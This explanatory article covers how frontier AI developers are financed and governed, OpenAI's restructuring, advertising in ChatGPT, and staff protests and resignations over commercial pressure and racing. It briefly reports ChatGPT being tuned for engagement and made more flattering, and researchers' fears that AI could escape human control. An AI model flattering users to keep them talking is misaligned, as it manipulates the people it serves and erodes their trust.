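# AI researchers' ethical objections to their employers' commercial motives and ties to contested leaders

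## How AI developers are financed and how their staff object

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company, SpaceX, now owns. Since 2018, some of their staff who build AI have objected to what their employers do for money. They have opposed military contracts, foreign state investors, executives' political donations and the growth of a trillion-dollar business out of a charity. They object on principle, meaning they think a decision is wrong whether or not it breaks a law or a contract. Many of their objections concern contested leaders, who are rulers, politicians, investors or executives whose conduct or politics many staff or members of the public object to, rightly or wrongly.

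### Why the models cost so much

A developer trains a model by gradually adjusting a huge number of numerical settings until the model handles a vast body of text, code and images well. Training uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and answering users' questions afterwards takes more chips. The industry calls this computing power "compute", and a developer has to order it long before knowing whether customers will pay for the result.

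Anthropic's accounts became public in 2026 as the company prepared to list on the stock market. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, put its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave its third-quarter 2026 revenue as $16.8 billion. At that pace, the commitments equal more than thirteen years of revenue. They are spread over many years, so this is not a sign of insolvency, but the company can honour them only if it keeps growing fast or raising money.

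Anthropic's financial pressure comes from what it has promised to buy, not from a shortage of cash. By Mowshowitz's reading, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. The commercial motive that staff object to, meaning the influence of revenue, investment, valuation or market position on a company's decisions, can therefore be strong even when the company has plenty of cash.

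### Where the money comes from

Venture firms, which buy stakes in young companies and profit if they grow, supplied much of the early capital. Two of them, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, held stakes worth about $25 billion each after Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO, the first sale of shares to the public) in November 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. Anthropic (2026) announced gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion from the public sale and another $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. The share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

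Those seven buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of them are also suppliers that already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers Anthropic financing to help pay the rent on it, and has now bought about $1 billion of its stock. Google paid about $10 billion for shares, which counted toward $20 billion of financing it had already agreed to provide if certain conditions were met. Part of a supplier's investment therefore returns to it, or to its partners, as payment for machines. The contracts also give suppliers a say over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if rent goes unpaid. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

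OpenAI made a similar bargain in its 2019 partnership with Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI received costly cloud computing in exchange for extensive rights over its work. The partnership also limited OpenAI's ability to raise money elsewhere until the two companies revised the terms in October 2025.

Reuters's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported that OpenAI closed the first $11 billion of a new round in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, from investors including SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, and MGX, an investment company backed by the state of Abu Dhabi. OpenAI had originally sought up to $30 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed a running total of $15 billion a few days later.

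Customers provide the rest, mostly businesses and individual subscribers. Governments are also customers, but they have paid comparatively little. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, roughly one per cent of what Anthropic earned in one quarter a year later. Staff who object to government work argue about what the government will do with the model, and seldom claim that their employer depends on the income.

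### Who owns and controls the companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do most work at least as well as people. OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring on October 28, 2025, that business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at that date, Microsoft roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees 47%; later funding rounds will have changed these shares. OpenAI calls this structure the strongest mission-focused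 governance in the industry. The company is still private but has filed confidentially for an IPO. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it was still paying Microsoft a fifth of its revenue.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a public offering, gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which decides the other three seats. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google owns 13.4%, but their class of shares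 carries no general vote. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would make the trust weaker than its board majority suggests.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of Google DeepMind and funds it largely from advertising and cloud revenue. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Alphabet's votes through special shares. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with its in-house AI group in 2023. DeepMind describes its purpose as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Google's AI Principles, published in 2018, included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, which Google removed in February 2025.

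Musk started xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe. It began as a Nevada benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion in its own IPO that June, with Musk keeping control. Sulaeman (2026) argued in *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision* that investors and regulators should have demanded better governance before investors bought in.

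Although the four developers differ in legal form, ordinary outside shareholders cannot outvote the people in charge at any of them. An employee who wants a decision reversed has to persuade a small group of people: founders, a foundation's board, or trustees.

### Equity pay

Frontier developers pay their staff partly in equity, often as options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion units of other equity. At the IPO's offer price of $83, someone with 100,000 options at that average price would have gained about $8 million on paper. Cameron cites estimates, based on a model rather than payroll records, suggesting that nearly all of the company's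 roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires and that as many as 2,800 passed $10 million.

Employees who resign in protest can lose equity, because they usually earn it in instalments over several years and forfeit the rest if they leave early. At a private company, they can generally sell their shares only when the company arranges or permits a sale, which gives it leverage over them. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers put even earned equity at risk if a departing employee refused to promise silence. Equity also creates a conflict of interest, because employees stand to profit from a contract or investor that raises the company's value, whether they defend it or object to it.

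But equity can also make it easier for employees to object. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) analyses the bargaining power of AI staff, which depends on how much a failure to agree would hurt the employer and how well the staff could bear the loss themselves. A dispute hurts the employer more when employees' skills are scarce, and employees can bear it better if they have savings. An engineer who has already sold $10 million of stock can afford to resign more easily than a new hire with three years of unvested options. The same pay package may therefore discourage an employee from objecting at first but make it easier a few years later.

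Anthropic's filing also includes a less common provision, a special class of shares for employees other than the founders. These shares carry no claim on profits, but they will give staff votes on certain limited matters in addition to their financial stake.

### The forms that objection takes

Most objections begin inside the company and become public only if managers refuse or ignore them. The main forms, from the most private to the most final, are these:

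- An internal message. In 2018 two anonymous Google employees circulated an email about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and complained that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".
- A petition to management. About 3,000 Google employees signed one in April 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage.
- An open letter to the public. In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published one that asked for a right to warn about the dangers of advanced AI.
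- An amicus brief, a statement to a court from people who are not parties to the case. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed one in April 2025 in Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring.
- A political donation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums) which set out to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. An OpenAI employee who disagreed could give Bores's campaign up to $3,500 per election.
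- A union. Google workers formed the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021.
- A resignation with a public statement. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Those who stay in their jobs usually sign in a personal capacity. Some of these objections are also whistleblowing, which means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority, a board or the public, but many only dispute a decision that is already public.

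Staff objections have sometimes worked. Two months after the Maven letter, Google announced it would not renew the contract, and later that year it dropped out of bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. In November 2018, a one-day walkout by 20,000 employees and contractors over sexual harassment helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff. Protests against technology companies' work for US immigration agencies had less clear results. Belfield attributed the successes to a coherent shared culture and the scarcity of AI talent, and quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, advising researchers to "vote with their feet".

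*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) is a later and broader analysis with more guarded conclusions. It traced 43 disputes over AI, including the 2021 boycott over Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted protest or made small concessions to gain time. Objectors' victories were often partial or reversible. Neither this study nor Belfield's provides a success rate. Belfield picked illustrative cases, and Pi and colleagues looked for well-documented, high-impact ones, so both leave out objections such as an internal message that a manager quietly ignored.

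### What they object to

Two people can sign the same letter for different reasons. It helps to ask what change would satisfy each of them.

Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities. His complaint would have applied whoever the company's investors and customers were, and only a change in how OpenAI made decisions could have addressed it.

An objection to the source of money would no longer apply if the same sum came from somewhere else. Anyone who thinks it wrong to take money from Abu Dhabi's rulers could object to MGX's investment in OpenAI on this ground. The objection includes two worries, that the investor will gain influence and that it will grow rich from the work. A company can address the first by selling non-voting shares, but this does not address the second, because those shares carry the same claim on profits as voting shares.

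Employees can object to their employer's association with a person even when no investment is involved. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for compute through 2029, according to the industry site The State of AI. Anthropic is the customer in this deal, and the chips are much like those from other suppliers. An Anthropic employee who objects to Musk might still object to the deal, but would not if someone else ran SpaceX.

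The Maven and Nimbus protesters objected to the use of the product. They demanded a red line, which is a use that the company commits in advance never to accept. A contract that enforced one could satisfy them regardless of who owned the company or why it sold the product.

Companies often respond to a different objection from the one their staff raised. For example, a public benefit charter addresses concerns about commercial motives but does little to reassure an employee who is worried about drones.

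### Main events, 2018–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–June 2018 | About 3,000 Google employees oppose Project Maven; Google decides not to renew the contract |
| November 2018 | 20,000 Google employees and contractors walk out over sexual harassment |
| 2019 | OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary and begins its partnership with Microsoft |
| January 2021 | Google workers form the Alphabet Workers Union |
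| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses chief executive Sam Altman; most of the staff threaten to leave, and Altman returns within days |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI and criticises its priorities in public |
| April 2025 | Twelve former OpenAI employees file an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring |
| October 28, 2025 | OpenAI turns its business into a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation |
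| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI |
| March 2026 | OpenAI and Google employees file an amicus brief backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon |
| June 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI file confidentially for IPOs; SpaceX raises $75 billion in its own |
| November 6, 2026 | News breaks that OpenAI has closed the first $11 billion of a round at a $1.25 trillion valuation |
| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange |

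## The view that profit displaces a developer's stated mission

One objection needs neither a contested leader nor a weapons contract. It holds that a company whose founders want to benefit the public will end up serving its investors, even if nobody there ever decides to give up the mission. The argument has five steps:

1. The founders set a public goal and mean it.
2. The goal costs more than donors will give, so the company sells investors a share of its future profits.
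3. Investors could put their money elsewhere, so they ask for terms that protect their return. Staff who hold equity come to share that interest.
4. Managers can measure what a product launch earns. They can rarely measure what another month of safety testing is worth, so the launch tends to win when the two compete.
5. Promises that limit revenue make it harder to raise money. Because the company needs the money for its mission, its leaders can revise those promises in the mission's name.

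Each decision may look reasonable when the company makes it, but after enough of them the company behaves like an ordinary business, and its mission no longer rules anything out.

On this view, profit can displace a developer's mission even when its leaders are sincere, so pointing to their sincerity does little to refute it. The view's most doubtful premise is that revenue and mission usually conflict. Customers pay for products they trust, and a developer that released something dangerous could lose them. OpenAI is the main test case because its founders wrote down, early and in detail, the commitments they would not let money change.

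### From charity to capped profit

OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that their nonprofit would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They feared that Google, which answers to shareholders, would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million. Much of this history comes from Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter that compares the leaders' early statements with their later plans.

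By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for compute and could not raise it as a charity. They created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. Only directors without a financial interest could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI also capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

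Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called this a "strange intermediate" between a nonprofit, where too little would happen, and a for-profit, where too much would happen. The 2019 change fits the second step of the drift argument, but it also looks like honest adaptation. The leaders had learned more about the cost of the work, said so publicly, and announced limits on themselves at the same time.

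Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Commentators often describe their departure as a revolt against commercialisation and the Microsoft deal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected both explanations in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Amodei had worked on turning the GPT-3 model into a product, and said the disagreement was over how to do such things and whom to trust to do them. The departure is therefore weaker evidence that profit displaced OpenAI's mission than the common account suggests. The founders have since built a listed company worth $1.5 trillion.

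Jan Leike's resignation bears more directly on the argument. In July 2023 OpenAI promised Leike's team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. When he left in May 2024, Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get compute, and that a long disagreement with the leadership over priorities had reached a breaking point. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Not for Private Gain says that OpenAI broke the promise. This claim is easier to check in principle than most claims about drift, because the company's records of who used which chips would settle it.

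### The dispute over nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would run all its operations. The nonprofit would hold shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI told a court that investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that would let some of them withhold committed money, or reclaim their investment with interest, if it failed to simplify its structure. The drift argument implies that investors will ask for such terms, and OpenAI cited them as a reason to restructure.

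Two groups of former employees tried to stop the plan. On April 11, 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge to accept an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The brief, as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case*, argued that if the nonprofit gave up its controlling role, it would "fundamentally violate its mission" and break faith with the employees and donors who had joined because of that role.

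The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* summarises the brief's account of staff who had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit's oversight. The brief also cites the charter's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The former employees argued that if shareholders controlled the company, they would push it to catch up instead.

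One of the twelve, Todor Markov, went further in a sworn declaration. According to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, Markov called the charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff and did nothing to check the company's growth. This accuses OpenAI of deceit, which needs more proof than a claim that it drifted from its mission. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a rival, but also had much of a life's savings in OpenAI shares and stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that it was adopting the same corporate form as Anthropic and xAI. This did not address the former employees' objection, since the nonprofit could survive and still lose control of the company. The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions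 before the court.

Ten former employees, five of whom had also joined the brief, signed Not for Private Gain with law professors, charities and Nobel laureates such as Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton. They addressed it to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Not for Private Gain bases its legal argument on OpenAI's founding document, which sets out the nonprofit's mission and rules out "the private gain of any person". Under Delaware law, directors of such a charity owe a special duty to that purpose. They have no legal power to do something that clearly threatens it, whatever price they get in return. The signatories compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

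The signatories asked the two officials to question OpenAI about its reasons and to halt the restructuring so that the nonprofit kept control. Much of their case was about who could enforce the mission. An attorney general can take a charity's directors to court on the public's behalf. In a public benefit corporation, they argued, only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and purpose, and shareholders have strong reasons to favour profit. They also argued that OpenAI had promised more than responsible development by a business, had benefited from that promise, and should not drop it under the pressure it was meant to withstand. They did not claim that a business could never build AGI responsibly.

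On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. A follow-up by Not for Private Gain (2025) called this a possible step in the right direction and asked for details. On May 15, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its charitable mission had "remained its North Star" and that it had changed its structure to pursue that mission against competitors focused on private gain.

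### What the October 2025 structure kept

The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring only after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the resulting structure with OpenAI's previous structure and its first proposal.

| | 2019–2025 | First proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
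| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Runs the business through its subsidiary | None beyond a minority shareholding | Appoints directors and can remove them; can halt the release of a model |
| Promise to assist a safer project near AGI | Yes | Not by default | Yes, though not in the certificate of incorporation |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once built | Yes | No | No |
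| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% by one report, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% by rumour | 26%, plus a right to more shares later; no caps |

The group judged the outcome contrary to OpenAI's mission but much better than the first proposal. It also found weaknesses not shown in the table. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people ran the business and were supposed to check it. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit itself now has a financial reason to prefer speed, because its right to further shares takes effect only if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI was then worth about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same.

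Critics who think OpenAI has drifted from its mission can point out that it made concessions only to officials who could sue it, while its defenders can reply that a committee of the nonprofit's board can now stop a product for safety reasons alone. Much depended on OpenAI having started as a charity. No charity regulator had a say when xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status, and no charity controls Anthropic, so the lack of a similar public fight at those companies is poor evidence that they have drifted less.

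### The Musk trial

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and later sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a money-making business. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took two hours to reject the claims on May 18, 2026. The jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and it did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026). *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that the jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. DW reported that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact, and substantial evidence showed that he had.

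The best-known lawsuit to argue that profit had displaced a developer's mission ended without a decision on that argument. Musk was also an awkward person to make it, because he owned a competitor and had led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025. Markov had insisted that the former employees' brief had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

In March 2026, before the verdict, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

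### Doubts about Sora

Some staff worried more about OpenAI's products than its legal form. On September 30, 2025, the company released Sora, a TikTok-like app with an endless feed of short AI-generated videos. The news site TechCrunch reported the next day that several researchers had publicly voiced unease. John Hallman, who worked on training models, found AI-based feeds frightening and had felt some concern when he first heard about the release, but he thought the team had done its best to design a good experience. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also worked at OpenAI, was both worried and excited, and thought it was too early to claim that Sora had avoided the faults of other social media.

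Altman told critics that the company mostly needed capital for AI that can do science, and that nearly all its research effort still went into AGI. He said products like Sora could please people along the way and help pay for compute. This defence relies on the fifth step of the drift argument, that a product with little connection to the mission is justified because it pays for the mission. Its strength depends on how much money and how many chips such a product uses, and how much money it brings in. A few posts by staff who also praised the app show that some were uneasy, but not how many.

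### Hitzig's resignation over advertising

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on February 9, 2026, the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there as a researcher, working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarises the essay she then published in the New York Times. She accepted that models are expensive and that ads can help pay for them, but she distrusted the effect of ad revenue on a company with OpenAI's data.

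Hitzig argues that people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and belief in God partly because they assume it has no "ulterior agenda". Advertisers will pay more to reach someone at the moment of need, which makes these conversations valuable. Longer conversations leave more room for ads and reveal more about the person, so OpenAI gains by keeping people talking, and a chatbot that flatters people is good at that. OpenAI had promised neither to sell users' data nor to optimise for time spent, but it had set these rules itself. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow them and feared that later ones would not, because OpenAI was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

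She cited Facebook as a precedent because it promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then retreated from both. Consumer law forbids companies to lie about their privacy rules but generally lets them change those rules by announcing new ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* adds that OpenAI was already tuning ChatGPT for engagement and making it more flattering despite internal warnings. The best-known case of flattery, an update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025, came before the company sold any ads, so advertising did not cause it. Advertising does, however, give OpenAI another reason to tolerate similar failures.

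Hitzig called it a "false choice" to say that a company must either run ads or shut out people who cannot pay, and she proposed three alternatives. A company could use profits from one group of customers, such as businesses, to subsidise another. It could accept independent oversight with real power over how it uses personal data. Or it could place users' data under a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests, for which she cited a Swiss model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* endorsed her warning but doubted the second remedy because Meta, in Gizmodo's view, had routinely ignored the Oversight Board it set up. The subsidy is the simplest of the three, but it directly reduces what investors could earn, so a company under the pressure she describes would be slow to adopt it.

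OpenAI had made its case for ads before she left. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on January 16, set out five principles: advertising must serve the mission, ads must not influence answers, conversations stay private from advertisers, users control how OpenAI uses their data, and trust comes before revenue. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, gave the moral argument in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026), saying that the mission is AGI for humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications and had helped to build Facebook's ad business, told Heath (2026) that ChatGPT's ads would look more like Google's, which respond to what a person is searching for. She said they would probably always bring in a minority of revenue.

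OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the terms of the test. Only adults on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan would see ads, and none would appear near health, mental health or politics. Free users could refuse ads altogether in exchange for fewer messages a day. Advertisers would receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but never the conversations. OpenAI, however, would choose ads by the topic of the conversation and by the user's past chats, unless the user switched personalisation off. It could therefore keep its privacy promise and still use conversations to sell ads, which was the possibility that worried Hitzig most.

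The business has grown quickly since:

- In March 2026 OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and announced tests outside the United States.
- By the end of August, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).
- In early October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced ads with pictures and gave advertisers more ways to measure results.
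- Later that month, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the totals at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

OpenAI has also changed how it selects ads. In February it said that it would put the most relevant ad first. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that by October a language model was working out what a user wanted from several turns of conversation, and the system was running auctions. Auctions also take into account how much advertisers will pay.

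None of this growth by itself breaks any of the five principles. Hitzig had predicted that they would hold at first, and OpenAI's finances show why they might not last. With more than a billion weekly users, $1 billion a year is about a dollar per user. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites internal forecasts that OpenAI would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. To pay for a meaningful part of free access, ads will have to earn far more from each user, and using the conversations more closely is an obvious way to do that.

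### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's strongest argument is that donations could not cover the cost of building frontier AI. Its funding round of March 2026 raised more than 900 times what donors gave the nonprofit in its early years. Without investors, it could have studied and criticised frontier AI but not built it. On this account, seeking capital carries out OpenAI's original plan, since it intended to build frontier AI before it had investors. Its charter, written in 2018, a year before the for-profit subsidiary existed, says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", and that it expects to need substantial resources.

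The company can also point to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and to its free version, which is open to people who couldn't afford a subscription. *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, makes a similar argument about the whole industry. It says that somebody has to pay for the computing, and that paywalls would be higher without advertisers. If the mission is to benefit all of humanity, wide use is part of it, and a critic who counts every popular product as drift from the mission is assuming what they need to show.

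The nonprofit also came out of the restructuring with a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and OpenAI announced that it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. According to Lawfare, Altman wrote in May 2025 that the founders "did not really know how AGI was going to get built, or used". The defence of the restructuring is that people who learn how a technology works should be free to change how they organise their work on it.

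The former employees answered the argument from cost by saying that money that keeps OpenAI ahead serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead than with a rival. In their view, the best reason to think so had been the nonprofit's legal duty to the public, so giving up that duty to stay ahead would weaken OpenAI's case for leading. OpenAI has since kept part of the duty, for safety and security decisions, so their reply is weaker but still applies to pricing, lobbying and advertising.

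### Telling drift from honest adaptation

A company would change its rules under either account, so a change alone doesn't show which is right. The reasons for the change and its timing are more informative. By 2019 OpenAI had learned that AI needed far more compute than its founders expected, which was a new fact about the work. The 2024 proposal is harder to explain this way. Altman already knew that compute was expensive in May 2023, when he told the US Senate that nonprofit control and capped profits kept the company focused on its mission. By the end of 2024, the most visible change was in investors' demands. Altman similarly reversed his view of advertising, calling ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024 and defending them two years later as a way to widen access.

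If profit is displacing the mission, the developer's changes should also consistently favor revenue. A developer that is adapting honestly will make some changes that lose it money, including some that no regulator has demanded. OpenAI postponed its advertising plans in December 2025 to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, PPC Land reported, but a better ChatGPT is also good for business, so the episode fits either explanation. A delayed release would be stronger evidence if the nonprofit's safety committee had ordered it over the objections of managers with revenue at stake. Not for Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to make the committee record its reasons when it decides, because reasons written afterwards can easily be made to look better. It also suggested watching whether the committee gets full-time staff and whether the nonprofit gets a chief executive independent of the company.

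Advertising offers the clearest test because OpenAI's promises about it are specific. Outside researchers could ask ChatGPT the same questions on accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. An auditor with access to OpenAI's training targets could check whether they reward time spent. Anyone can watch whether the list of topics closed to ads gets shorter, or whether users who refuse ads start to lose more than a few daily messages. Hitzig's account gains a good deal of support if those limits loosen as OpenAI approaches a stock-market listing, but loses much of its support if they hold while ad revenue grows tenfold.

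## The view that commercial competition makes every developer reckless

A developer could limit its investors' influence and still take risks because of its competitors. Staff have raised this objection against Anthropic as much as against OpenAI. They argue that as long as several companies are racing to build the most capable AI, each will move faster than it thinks safe, and that founding a more careful company only adds another competitor.

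They are mostly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Developers do not yet know how to make such a system pursue the goals people give it, a problem they call alignment. Developers also expect AI to take over much of the work of designing its successors, which they call recursive self-improvement. A company that reached that stage first might pull far ahead of its rivals, so the reward for racing could be largest when the work is most dangerous.

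### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He did this work first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

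CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes his posts at length. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public.

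The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Coxon did not claim the safety work at either company was fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. His warning about Anthropic was a prediction of what competition will do, based on a short stay there.

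He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, a rival, but had criticised it at least as harshly.

On October 5 Coxon testified to the New York City Council. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, among the other witnesses. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reported that the former employees described a reckless culture at the companies. Coxon said the companies still had the "startup mindset" of moving quickly and repairing the damage afterwards, which he thought acceptable for a photo-sharing app but not for technology this powerful. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI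 on the current path. His testimony went further than the September interview because it described how the companies already behave.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed parts of Coxon's account within a day or so. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) adds that he considered the risk from current models low.

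Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Marks also said that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

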